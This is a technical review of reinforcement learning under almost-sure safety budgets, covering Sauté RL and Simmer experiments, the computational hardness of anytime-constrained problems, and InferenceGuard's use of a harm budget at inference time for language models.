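In the separate test runs in Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues still report a few outliers over the budget, and a few runs in which the agent gave up much of its reward, apparently to stay safe. They had also tuned wrapped TRPO for this task, using 10,000 steps per epoch instead of the default 1,000, but left Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their default settings.

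The Reacher results are harder to interpret because the printed formula for the safety cost can't be the one used in the experiments. Under that formula, each step in the unsafe region adds at least 75, but even the unconstrained agent's runs have a total cost of only about 18.

### Removing the budget or the penalty

Sootla and colleagues removed one part of the construction at a time to find out which parts matter. Without the penalty, nothing discourages the agent from exceeding the budget, and wrapped TRPO behaved like ordinary TRPO on the double pendulum.

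Without the remaining budget in the state, the agent still incurred the penalty but couldn't anticipate it. On the double pendulum, it became much too cautious, left a large part of the budget unused and did considerably worse at the task. The left/right example is an extreme case of the same problem, because a safe agent that can't observe its accumulated damage never goes left.

Removing the budget from the state made little difference on the single pendulum. All test runs started near the same position, so the accumulated cost was similar at the same point in every run and the agent did not need the budget as an input. An experimenter who tests only on tasks like this might wrongly conclude that the remaining budget is unnecessary.

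### Penalties from 0 to 100,000

Sootla and colleagues trained wrapped TRPO on the double pendulum for 600 epochs with six values of the penalty $n$ and a budget of 40. The returns below are their task costs with the sign reversed.

| Penalty $n$ | Mean return | Middle 90% of returns | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 61.5 to 86.7 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
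| 10 | 71.7 | 64.3 to 83.0 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 72.7 to 91.2 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 80.2 to 89.2 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 67.2 to 86.7 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 67.2 to 85.8 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even with $n=0$, at least 95% of runs stayed within the budget. The reported totals are negative, so the task costs are evidently rewards with the sign reversed, not values between 0 and 1 as the paper states. Setting $n=0$ therefore punishes a violation, because the agent earns nothing more afterwards, whereas with costs between 0 and 1 a violation would save it all further costs. It also satisfies the condition that the penalty be at least as large as any task cost. However, an agent that has used up its budget neither gains nor loses by continuing, so it has no reason to stop in time, which may explain why some runs went over.

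Raising $n$ to 100 reduced the number of outliers over the budget. At 10,000 and 100,000, outliers became more common again in both safety and task performance. The table can't show this, because up to 25 of the 500 test runs could exceed the budget without affecting the 95th percentile.

Sootla and colleagues attribute the new outliers to numerical problems in training but did not test this explanation. The explanation is plausible because the network must estimate very large and very small values at the same time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100. A violation with 100 steps left adds a total penalty of about 63 times $n$, or 6.3 million for $n=100{,}000$. A 0.01% error in estimating this penalty is about 630, several times the whole range of task values. An exact optimum only becomes safer as the penalty grows, so the theory gives a lower limit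 for $n$. In practice, learning also imposes an upper limit, and there is no guarantee that any value of $n$ satisfies both.

### Budgets not used in training

Sootla and colleagues tested whether one policy can work for several budgets by training policies on the double pendulum with a budget of 60 and testing them with budgets of 40 and 80. The results were similar to those of policies trained for 40 and 80, except that some of their runs exceeded the budget.

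Both tests differ somewhat from the training. A policy trained with a budget of 60 has often had 40 units left, but only partway through a run. It has never had 80 units left, so the network has to extrapolate. Drawing a new budget between 5 and 100 at the start of each training run removes both problems, and policies trained this way kept within the budget more reliably than those trained only with 60. A Lagrangian method has no comparable option because its policy does not take the budget as an input, so a new limit normally requires retraining.

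### What 500 runs without a violation can show

Sootla and colleagues describe the wrapped policies on the single pendulum as safe with probability one because no test run exceeded the budget. As with the tests of the robot that learned a barrier, a finite number of runs can't establish this. If each run exceeds the budget with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all stay within it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ for which this is still at least 5% is

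$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

For 500 runs this upper bound is 0.6%, so the data are compatible with one violation in every 170 runs. For PETS, with 125 runs, it is 2.4%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a violation.

The 500 runs also come from only 5 policies, so the bound of 0.6% applies to their average violation rate. For any one policy, with 100 runs, the bound is 3%. For estimating how often training produces an unsafe policy, the sample size is 5. By the same calculation, up to 45% of further training attempts could produce an unsafe policy even if all five were perfectly safe.

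A single violation is enough to prove that a policy does not satisfy the almost-sure constraint in the simulator. The experiments therefore show conclusively that Lagrangian TRPO and CPO are not safe in this sense, and that at least some of the wrapped policies in Safety Gym are not either.

In the penalty experiment, the 95th percentile of the safety cost was about 39.5 against a budget of 40, so the agent was often one upright step away from a violation. This is the intended behaviour, because leaving budget unused means giving up reward. But with so small a margin, a slightly heavier pole or a delayed motor could turn many safe runs into violations, and tests in an unchanged simulator would not reveal this.

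### Changing the budget during training

The wrapper does nothing to prevent violations while the agent is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up paper, introduces Simmer, a method that aims to reduce these violations by starting with a strict budget and raising it gradually. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of harm early in training. A strict budget also leaves a buffer. If the final limit is 25 and the current budget is 10, an agent that reaches 18 has exceeded its current budget but not the final limit. Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task under every budget in the sequence.

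One version uses a PI controller, a feedback rule that reacts to the current error and to the sum of past errors. After each epoch $k$, it compares a planned budget $d_k^{\text{ref}}$ with the observed safety cost. Let $e_k$ be the planned budget minus the observed cost. The next budget is

$$d_{k+1}=d_k+\operatorname{clip}\Big(K_p e_k+K_i\sum_{j\le k}e_j,\;-\delta,\;\delta\Big),$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ set the strength of the two reactions, $\delta$ is the largest permitted change, and the sum covers a window of recent epochs. For an almost-sure constraint, the observed cost is the highest in any run of the epoch. If the plan is 20 and the worst run costs 26, the error is −6 and the budget falls.

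The other version uses Q-learning to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It rewards lowering the budget after clear violations and raising it when costs are well below the budget. This needs less planning, because the designer supplies a list of budgets but doesn't have to decide when to change them.

On the single pendulum with an almost-sure constraint, both versions had considerably fewer training runs that exceeded the budget than wrapped PPO. The controller did better than Q-learning, but it also had more prior information. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable for an agent that knows nothing about its environment.

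The controller can also smooth its error signal to avoid overreacting to noise. With strong smoothing, violations continued throughout training, probably because the controller filtered out isolated violations, which it must react to when the constraint is almost-sure.

The largest Simmer experiments, on six standard Safety Gym tasks, use average constraints, so they provide little evidence about almost-sure safety. The schedule raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over the whole of training, the average safety cost per step was 22% to 30% lower than with the PID Lagrangian method alone. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule itself. An agent that always uses its full budget and spends equal time at 10, 15, 20 and 25 has an average cost of 17.5, which is 30% less than 25. At the end of training, the safety cost was slightly higher with Simmer in four of the six tasks.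 Returns were higher in two tasks and lower in four, with the largest loss in one of the car tasks (23.97 instead of 27.46).

More surprisingly, adding the remaining budget to the state helped even with average constraints. On the single pendulum, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging without this addition, but with it almost never exceeded the limit on the mean cost. Sootla and colleagues explain why the extra state is needed using an example of two safe paths that cross in a hazardous region. At the crossing, a robot needs a record of which path it took, because switching to the other might take it over the budget.

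This is a good argument when the constraint must hold almost surely, but under an average constraint a policy without memory can be optimal, at least if the problem discounts rewards and safety costs equally over an infinite run. The benefit in the experiment probably comes from easier learning. An agent that sees its remaining budget gets information about safety at every step, and its value estimates can differ between a run that is nearly over the limit and one that has just begun.

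### Independent implementations and benchmarks

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a library of several dozen algorithms, provides independent implementations of both methods, each for PPO and TRPO. A user switches from an ordinary constrained problem to a Sauté problem by replacing one component, the "adapter" between the environment and the learning algorithm. This supports the claim that the construction is easy to reuse. Ji and colleagues say that they tested the library's algorithms for consistency with the original papers. But their comparison with two other libraries covers standard unconstrained algorithms such as PPO and SAC, so it does not measure how safe the implementations of the two methods are.

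Many of the same researchers also built *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, and used it to analyse 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Its formal problem limits the expected safety cost, so it is a poor benchmark for almost-sure methods. A suitable one would report the share of runs that exceed the budget and the cost of the worst run.

It would also need tasks that an agent can solve safely from every starting position. Safety Gym usually places hazards at random, so some violations may be inevitable, and counting violations doesn't separate these from the agent's mistakes. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in fixed positions in their experiments to avoid problems without a solution.

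### A larger state, several constraints and violations in training

One more input adds little computation to a neural network. The point robot's state, for example, grows from 46 numbers to 47. But the agent has to learn how to act with each remaining budget, and Sootla and colleagues expect a Lagrangian method to need less data. They suggest making use of the budget's known transitions. For example, if a step with a safety cost of 2 was recorded with 10 units left, we also know that the same step would have reduced a budget of 5 units to 3. An algorithm that learns from stored data could therefore reuse each step with many budgets.

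Each additional constraint needs its own budget in the state. In a tabular problem where each remaining budget is a whole number from 0 to 5, one constraint multiplies the number of states by 6 and three multiply it by 216. The infinite-cost construction extends easily to several constraints because the cost can become infinite as soon as any budget is negative. With finite penalties, it is less clear, for instance, whether breaking two limits should incur a larger penalty than breaking one. Sootla and colleagues did not test problems with more than one constraint.

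Violations during training are the most serious limit on practical use. The agent learns about the penalty by incurring it, so the method suits training in a simulator but not on a machine that can break. Simmer reduces the number of violations but requires more training, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies for different budgets.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list Sauté among the methods that are safe only once training has converged. Researchers working on learning in the real world treat this as a reason to use other methods. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, track the cost accumulated during a run, as Sauté does, but their agent switches to a known cautious policy when this cost plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the budget. The methods in both papers need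 prior knowledge of a safe policy and guarantee only that the expected cost stays within the limit. Wendl and colleagues compare their method with three other algorithms for average constraints, so their results don't show how it would perform against Sauté on an almost-sure budget.

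## How hard the problem is to compute (2023 onwards)

If the state includes the accumulated cost or the remaining budget, ordinary dynamic programming solves a finite constrained problem exactly. The time this takes depends on how many different values the accumulated cost can have. If damage comes in whole units and the budget is 5, only six values are within the budget. If the costs are numbers like 3.17 and 0.482, the number of possible values can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth in runs with a fixed number of steps $H$ under their anytime constraint, which limits the accumulated cost at every step.

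### Packing a knapsack one item at a time

In the knapsack problem, we have $n$ items with weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, and we look for the most valuable selection with total weight at most $B$. McMahan and Zhu write this as an MDP with one state, two actions and $n$ steps. At step $i$, the agent either takes item $i$, for a reward of $v_i$ and a safety cost of $w_i$, or skips it at no safety cost. The agent satisfies the constraint exactly when the items it takes fit into the knapsack.

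Suppose the weights are 6, 5 and 5, the values are 7, 5 and 5, and the budget is 10. An agent that takes every item that still fits takes only the first and earns 7. If it skips the first item, it can take the other two and earn 10. To decide about the first item, the agent has to know how well later items would fill the remaining space, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional item.

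Randomisation doesn't help, because every randomised policy has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as good. A polynomial-time algorithm for anytime constraints, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, would therefore also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. It would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

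McMahan and Zhu's first theorem is that the problem is NP-complete even with a single constraint, one state, two actions, and deterministic, non-negative integer costs and rewards. It remains hard if the agent has to fix all its actions in advance. It also remains hard if costs and rewards don't change over time, as long as there are enough states to give each item its own. But under an average constraint, linear programming finds an optimal randomised policy in polynomial time.

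An NP-hard problem is "NP-complete" if we can also check a proposed solution in polynomial time. We can clearly do this for deterministic problems, where a solution is a list of $n$ actions. If costs are random, a policy may need a separate action for each of exponentially many accumulated costs, so the general problem could be harder.

### With two budgets, even staying safe is hard

With one budget, a feasible policy is easy to find if one exists: as with minimal budgets, the agent chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost in each state. This no longer works with two budgets, because the action that uses the least of one budget may use up the other.

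McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any feasible policy is NP-hard when there are two or more constraints. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. At step $i$, the agent must charge the number $x_i$ to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total, so it can stay within both only by using up each one exactly. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, the agent succeeds by charging 3 and 6 to one budget and 4 and 5 to the other. A feasible policy exists exactly when the list can be divided equally, so finding one is at least as hard as the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

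Approximation is hard for the same reason. An algorithm that always returns a feasible policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, or at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the optimum, must find a feasible policy whenever one exists. Both kinds of approximation are therefore NP-hard for every $\varepsilon>0$, which is the second theorem. The theorem requires at least two constraints, though the abstract doesn't mention this, and later work shows that the claim is false with only one constraint.

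### Why minimal budgets are still cheap to find

Castellano and colleagues showed that an agent needs relatively few samples to learn the smallest damage budget with which each action is safe. McMahan and Zhu object that these budgets do not necessarily lead to efficient solutions, because the problem is NP-hard even with a budget of 1.

In the knapsack MDP, the minimal budget is $w_i$ for taking item $i$ and 0 for skipping it. The agent can read these values off the list of items and use them to see which items still fit, but not to decide which to take. With a single budget, finding the safe actions is easy, but choosing the most rewarding among them is hard.

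But the objection does not apply when damage comes in whole units. A budget of 1 is hard only if costs can be fractions, as when we divide a knapsack problem's weights and budget by $B$. If each step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, a budget of 1 requires only two copies of the state space. A run of $H$ steps can do at most $H$ units of damage, so $H+1$ copies are enough for any budget. The corresponding knapsack problem is trivial because all items with nonzero weight weigh the same, so we take the most valuable ones.

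A large budget doesn't make the minimal budgets harder to compute either. If the policy that always picks the action with the lowest minimal budget could do damage in a state and later return to that state, it could repeat the loop any number of times, so no finite budget would be enough. A finite minimal budget is therefore at most $|S|+1$, where the extra unit allows for the first action, and we can treat anything larger as infinite.

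For larger whole-number costs, the work grows with the size of the budget $B$. With 50 items, a table of the best value for each item and remaining budget has about 50,000 entries for $B=1{,}000$ and about $5\cdot10^{16}$ for $B=10^{15}$, although the second budget is only 12 digits longer. The work therefore grows exponentially in the length of the input, the measure used in complexity theory. The hard knapsack instances are those with very large or very precise numbers.

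The two results also measure different things. Castellano and colleagues count observations, while the hardness proofs assume the algorithm has a complete model, and they count its computing steps. An agent may need little data to learn what is safe but a very long computation to find the best safe policy.

### How many accumulated costs can occur

For an exact solution, McMahan and Zhu build the augmented MDP forwards from the start:

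1. Begin with the starting state and an accumulated cost of zero.
2. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, keep only the actions that are certain not to exceed the budget at this step.
3. Add all pairs to which these actions can lead, and repeat until step $H$.

Some pairs may have no actions left. They get a value of minus infinity, so that the agent avoids every action that might lead to them. Any standard algorithm can then solve the resulting unconstrained MDP, whose optimal policy is also optimal under the anytime constraint.

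Let $D$ be the largest number of different accumulated costs that can occur at any one step. If an action has at most $m$ possible costs, the computation takes time proportional to $H|S|^2|A|mD$. The number of samples a learning algorithm needs also grows in proportion to $D$. If each step costs 0 or 1, the accumulated cost has at most 31 possible values after 30 steps. If 30 items cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every selection of items has a different total, so there can be over a billion values.

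In general, if all costs are multiples of a common unit and have at most $k$ binary digits, then for $d$ constraints

$$D\le\big(H\,2^{k+1}\big)^{d}.$$

For 100 steps and one constraint, this is 51,200 for 8-bit costs and about $3.7\cdot10^{21}$ for 64-bit costs. The method therefore runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size. McMahan and Zhu remark that real computers use a fixed precision, so the running time is polynomial on any real system. This helps little at 64 bits, given the size of the figure above, and they acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

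In experiments with random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for only 15 steps. The paper attributes this to a running time of roughly $30\cdot D^2$ with $D = 2^{15}$, or 32 billion operations. However, its own analysis gives a bound proportional to $D$, which is about a million operations here. A better implementation should therefore be much faster at this size, although each further step would still double the work.

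### Rounding the costs down

Since finding a feasible policy can be NP-hard, McMahan and Zhu allow the agent to exceed the budget slightly. They choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and round each cost down to the nearest multiple of $\ell=\varepsilon/H$. Rounding lowers each cost by less than $\ell$, so after $H$ steps the true total exceeds the rounded total by less than $\varepsilon$.

With a horizon of 10, non-negative costs, a budget of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, costs are rounded down to multiples of 0.01, and the recorded total has one of 101 values from 0 to 1. If each step costs 0.109, the agent records 0.10 each time, so after ten steps the recorded total is exactly 1 while the true total is 1.09.

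The reward is at least as high as the true optimum. Rounding down never raises a total, so every policy that satisfies the original constraint also satisfies the rounded one.

For a fixed number of constraints, this takes polynomial time if the largest possible cost is at most polynomial in the size of the model. If costs are larger, one can use a relative tolerance, which allows a total of $B(1+\varepsilon)$ and sets $\ell=\varepsilon |B|/H$. The largest cost then only needs to be at most a polynomial multiple of $|B|$. This condition doesn't restrict problems with non-negative costs, because the agent may never take an action that could cost more than $B$. For these problems, the number of levels is about $H/\varepsilon$ for any budget, so a budget of a billion with a 10% tolerance also needs 101 levels for 10 steps. For one constraint, the running time grows as $H^3|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$.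 Three constraints would require $101^3$ combinations of levels, or about a million.

Some bound on the costs is necessary when they can be negative. To prove this, McMahan and Zhu start from a list of whole numbers $x_i$ with an even sum $X$. The agent may first give up some reward to lower its safety cost by $X$. It can then take items that each add $2x_i$ to both its cost and its reward, but its total cost must stay within a budget of 1. In the printed version, the agent gives up a reward of $X$ and the target is a reward of 0, but an agent that does nothing also reaches this target. The proof works if we reduce the loss to $X-1$ and require a reward of at least 1. The agent then needs the cost reduction and items whose numbers add up to at least $X/2$. If they add up to more, the final cost is at least 2, which is above the budget even with a relative tolerance of, for example, 50%. The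 agent can therefore reach the target within the budget only if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums.

An overrun of $\varepsilon$ still violates an almost-sure constraint. Running the same algorithm with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$ keeps the true total within $B$, but the reward is then only guaranteed to reach the optimum for the smaller budget, which can be far below the optimum for $B$. If the only valuable item weighs exactly 1, reducing the budget from 1 to 0.9 leaves the agent with no reward. With two or more constraints, there may be no feasible policy for the smaller budgets.

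In experiments, this strict version did much better than the worst case. McMahan and Zhu drew item weights and values at random between 0 and 1 and tested horizons of up to 50 steps. The optimal reward lies between the rewards of the strict version and the version with an overrun, and these two were close even in the worst trial. Random weights rarely produce a single item that determines the result.

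The speed test is less informative. The rounded method solved 100-step problems in 2 seconds, but the budget was 100 and no item weighed more than 1, so no selection could exceed the budget. With a tolerance of 100%, it took less than a thousandth of a second. At that tolerance, $\ell$ is at least 1, so practically every cost rounds down to zero and the algorithm has no accumulated cost to track.

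### Infinite runs

McMahan and Zhu only sketch an extension to infinite runs, in which both rewards and safety costs are discounted. We cut off the run once the remaining discounted costs can total at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cut-off comes after 688 steps, as in the earlier calculation for task costs. If rounding has a further tolerance of 0.1, the total overrun is at most 0.2. For non-negative costs and a budget of 1, this requires 6,881 levels. The cut-off also ignores later rewards, so the policy may fall slightly short of the optimal reward.

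This cut-off doesn't work with an undiscounted budget, because harm at step 689 counts in full. The agent would also need to be in a state from which its remaining budget is enough for the rest of the run.

### Rounding the rewards instead

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows how to satisfy a single budget constraint exactly while giving up only a little reward. The method computes the lowest worst-case cost at which the agent can earn a given reward $v$, rather than the highest reward within a budget. The state therefore contains the reward still to be earned instead of the remaining budget. In the knapsack problem, this means finding the lightest selection worth at least $v$. The optimal reward is the largest $v$ whose cost is at most $B$.

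If transitions are random, the agent has to decide how much to earn in each possible next state. Suppose an action leads to state X or Y with equal probability, and the agent must earn 5 on average from there. In X, earning 5 costs 3 units of the budget and earning 10 costs 4. In Y, earning 5 costs 1 and earning 10 costs 6. Earning nothing is free. Aiming for 10 in X and nothing in Y has a worst-case cost of 4, and the reverse has a worst-case cost of 6. Aiming for 5 in both states is best, with a worst-case cost of 3.

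Under an average constraint, choosing these targets can be as hard as a knapsack problem. McMahan's general algorithm sets the targets one next state at a time and rounds the partial sums. An almost-sure constraint makes the choice easier, because for any cost limit we can look up the highest reward that each next state allows within the limit and check whether the average is high enough.

There can still be exponentially many values of $v$, so the algorithm rounds them. The rounding errors reduce the reward, but the constraint is still satisfied. McMahan proves that the algorithm either correctly reports that no policy is feasible or returns a feasible policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. It runs in polynomial time if rewards are at most polynomial in the size of the model. If rewards are non-negative, a second version guarantees at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the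 optimum and can handle much larger rewards. Some condition of this kind on the rewards is necessary.

The policies are deterministic, and this restriction does not worsen the optimal value under an almost-sure constraint. The same algorithm covers deterministic policies under an average constraint. Whether that problem could be approximated in polynomial time had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The algorithm can handle only one of these constraints at a time, as expected from the hardness result for two budgets.

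The method runs in polynomial time but may still be slow. The running-time bound for the first version is proportional to $H^7|S|^5|A|r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this expression equals $4\cdot10^{15}$. McMahan describes how to reduce the running time but leaves open whether a fundamentally faster method exists.

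### Several agents and several kinds of constraint

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) extends anytime constraints to games in which each player has a budget. In an equilibrium, all players stay within their budgets, and no player can earn more by switching to another policy that keeps everyone within budget. Whether one player's action is safe may depend on what the others do. For instance, two lorries may each be able to cross a weak bridge alone but not together.

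With two players there are two budgets, so the problem can again encode the partition problem. Determining whether a feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard even in a zero-sum game with one state, two joint actions and deterministic whole-number costs. As with one agent, exact solutions take polynomial time if the costs need little precision. Rounding gives approximately feasible equilibria if the largest cost is at most a polynomial multiple of the budget.

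A single agent may also face constraints of different kinds. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for such combinations, using the example of a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an average constraint on CO2 and a chance constraint on wear and tear. The algorithm loses no reward but may exceed the limits by up to $\varepsilon$, and matching lower bounds show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The result also covers continuous states and chance constraints, for which no polynomial-time approximation was previously known. An agent with several almost-sure budgets therefore has to accept a small overrun or set aside part of each budget in advance, which may leave it without a feasible policy.

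## Almost-sure constraints on language model output (2025 onwards)

We can describe a language model, like the knapsack agent, as making one choice after another in a deterministic world. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice adds a token to the text. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use this description to apply the Sauté construction to text generation, aiming to keep a model's responses within a harm budget without retraining the model. They are a different team from the Ji and colleagues behind OmniSafe, and two of them also worked on Sauté RL. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026). The theorems and experiments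 described below appeared in the February 2025 version.

### A response as a run of an MDP

The state $s_t$ consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action $y_t$ is the next token. The task cost is zero until the response ends, when it becomes the negative of the whole response's score from a reward model, a network trained to rate helpfulness. Another network, the cost model, scores the harm in the text and can score incomplete responses. Its score is the safety cost $l$, and the remaining budget follows the usual rule $z_{t+1}=(z_t-l)/\gamma$ with $z_0=d$.

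Since transitions are deterministic, the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. Some deterministic policy is optimal, and it gives one response to each prompt. The exact problem is therefore to find, for each prompt, the most helpful response whose total harm is within the budget. An ordinary language model can't satisfy the constraint if it samples from its full distribution, because every token has a positive probability and so the model can produce any harmful text.

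In earlier examples the agent needed the remaining budget because the state did not record past harm. Here the state contains the whole text, so anyone with the cost model can compute $z$ from it. Adding $z$ to the state gives the agent no new information, but it saves recomputing the total.

The budget also ranks responses differently from a Lagrangian score, which adds $\lambda$ times the harm to the task cost (the negative of the reward), so that lower is better. Suppose the budget is 10 and $\lambda=5$. A response with a reward of 9 and a harm of 8 is better under the budget than one with a reward of 5 and a harm of 2, because both are within the budget and the first has the higher reward. The second has the better Lagrangian score (5 against 31). The Lagrangian score can also rank a response that exceeds the budget above one that doesn't. A response with a reward of 4 and a harm of 10.1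 scores 46.5, while one with a reward of 2 and a harm of 9.9 scores 47.5.

### The latent-space MDP

Ji and colleagues want a small network, the critic, to judge unfinished responses. Instead of reading the text, it uses numbers that the language model has already computed. These are $h_t$, the stored "keys and values" with which the model refers back to earlier tokens, and $o_t$, the output from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Let $\phi$ be the function that maps a text to $(h_t,o_t)$. The latent-space MDP has states $(h,o,z)$, and its costs and transitions must match those of the original:

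$$\bar c_n(\phi(s),z,y)=\tilde c_n(s,z,y),$$

$$\bar p(\phi(s'),z'\mid\phi(s),z,y)=p(s',z'\mid s,z,y).$$

This is an assumption about $\phi$, although the paper calls it a definition. If two texts had the same internal numbers but different harm scores, no function $\bar c_n$ could satisfy the first equation. The assumption is mild here because the model stores keys and values for every token, and these normally identify the text. But the critic compresses them and may lose some of this information.

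As in Sauté RL, the penalised cost $\bar c_n$ must be bounded, measurable, non-negative and lower semicontinuous (A1) and the transitions weakly continuous (A2), but here these conditions need to hold only for each token separately. Parts (a) and (b) of Theorem 1 extend the earlier results to the latent-space MDP: the Bellman equation holds for every finite penalty $n$, some optimal policy depends only on $(h,o,z)$, and the optimal values rise to that of the infinite-cost problem as $n$ grows. By part (c), which is new, the optimal latent policy is also optimal for the original problem if the agent applies it to $\phi(s)$. Theorem 2 corresponds to Theorem 3 of Sootla and colleagues, which links the infinite-cost problem to the almost-sure constraint.

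The printed proof of part (c) compares the latent policy only with other policies that act through $\phi$, but a policy that reads the text directly can't do better either. Because the costs and transitions match, assigning each text the optimal value of its latent state satisfies the Bellman equation of the original problem. For finite $n$ and $\gamma<1$, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the latent and original problems have the same optimal value.

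### Counting a budget of exactly zero as a violation

Sootla and colleagues impose the penalty when $z<0$, but Ji and colleagues impose it when $z\le0$. The cost is then $n$ at $z=0$ and lower for every positive $z$. If $z$ can be any real number, this jump means the cost isn't lower semicontinuous, so A1 fails. The appendix doesn't address the jump. It relies on A1 for lower semicontinuity and at one point describes the costs as continuous.

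The theorem still holds because the agent chooses among finitely many tokens. With finitely many actions, we can exchange the limit and the minimum without assuming continuity, as in the earlier discussion of infinite costs. If responses also have a maximum length, each prompt has only finitely many possible responses, so $z$ takes only finitely many values for that prompt.

Theorem 2 needs a small correction. The constraint allows a total harm of exactly $d$, but the modified cost treats it as a violation. If the most helpful permitted response uses up the budget exactly, it has infinite cost, and the solution to the infinite-cost problem is a worse response. With $d=0$, the response is in violation before the first token, so every policy has infinite cost. Replacing $z\le0$ with $z<0$ fixes both errors. The experiments use a budget of 10, and a network's scores will hardly ever add up to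 exactly that.

A1 also requires task costs to be non-negative, but the average rewards in the experiments are positive, which makes the task costs negative. Adding a constant to the final cost fixes this without changing the ranking of responses of equal length. With discounting, the constant slightly favours longer responses because it is discounted more.

### InferenceGuard

The algorithm, InferenceGuard, searches for a good response in blocks of 32 tokens:

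1. Sample $N$ continuations of the text so far from the unchanged language model.
2. Score each continuation by its actual or predicted task cost if it passes a safety check, and by the penalty $n$ otherwise.
3. If none passes, sample again, this time excluding every token that a failed continuation had at the same position.
4. Keep the $K$ best continuations and extend them by another block. When the responses are complete, return the best one.

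The experiments use $N=128$, $K=32$ and at most two rounds of sampling per block. A response of 128 tokens therefore takes four blocks and 16,384 sampled tokens, or twice as many if every block needs a second round. (The printed formulas score continuations by their cost, while the pseudocode keeps the highest scores, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.)

The simplest safety check, which requires a cost model that can score unfinished text, tests whether any budget is left. It can accept a continuation that has done little harm so far but is about to answer a dangerous question. The critic is meant to prevent this by estimating the probability that the budget will still be positive at the end, and a continuation passes if that estimate is above one half. The critic also estimates the final task cost. These two estimates are enough because violations are permanent, so the budget's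 final sign shows whether one occurred.

Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five responses that the language model wrote to each of the 37,400 training prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-testing dataset. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the language model's size. It learns how the model's responses usually end, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the value of the best possible continuation. If 60% of the model's continuations from some point are harmful, the critic will probably reject that point, even though the search might easily have found one of the safe 40%. It will probably also accept a point from which 40% are harmful.

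Choosing the penalty is much easier than in the problems discussed earlier. A finished response has cost $n$ if it breaks the constraint and its discounted task cost otherwise. The response fully determines this cost, so the penalty is never multiplied by a small probability of violation. Any $n$ above the largest possible task cost therefore gives every safe response a lower cost than every unsafe one. The critic's two outputs are trained on separate targets that don't contain $n$, so a large penalty can't cause the numerical problems that Sootla and colleagues suspected with penalties of 10,000 or more.

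### Results on two models

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on two models with 7 billion parameters each: Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. The safety rate is the share of responses with a total harm score of at most 10. The full test set has 3,400 prompts.

The baselines are other methods that steer a model without retraining it. Best-of-N samples $N$ complete responses and picks the best. Beam search samples and selects in blocks, like InferenceGuard, but has no second round. ARGS chooses one token at a time using the reward model. These methods normally don't account for safety, so Ji and colleagues added a Lagrangian score, with $\lambda=5$ in most tests. They also applied the budget rule to Best-of-N and beam search. The table shows the average reward, safety rate and seconds per response.

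| Method | Alpaca: reward | Safety rate | Time | Beaver: reward | Safety rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 6.15 | 29.47% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, Lagrangian | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best of 200, budget rule | 7.51 | 60.07% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beam search, Lagrangian, $N=128$ | 6.58 | 50.19% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.35% | 64 |
| Beam search, budget rule, $N=128$ | 8.29 | 58.89% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.36% | 39 |
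| ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | 81.6% | 78 | 0.01 | 98.4% | 90 |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.14% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
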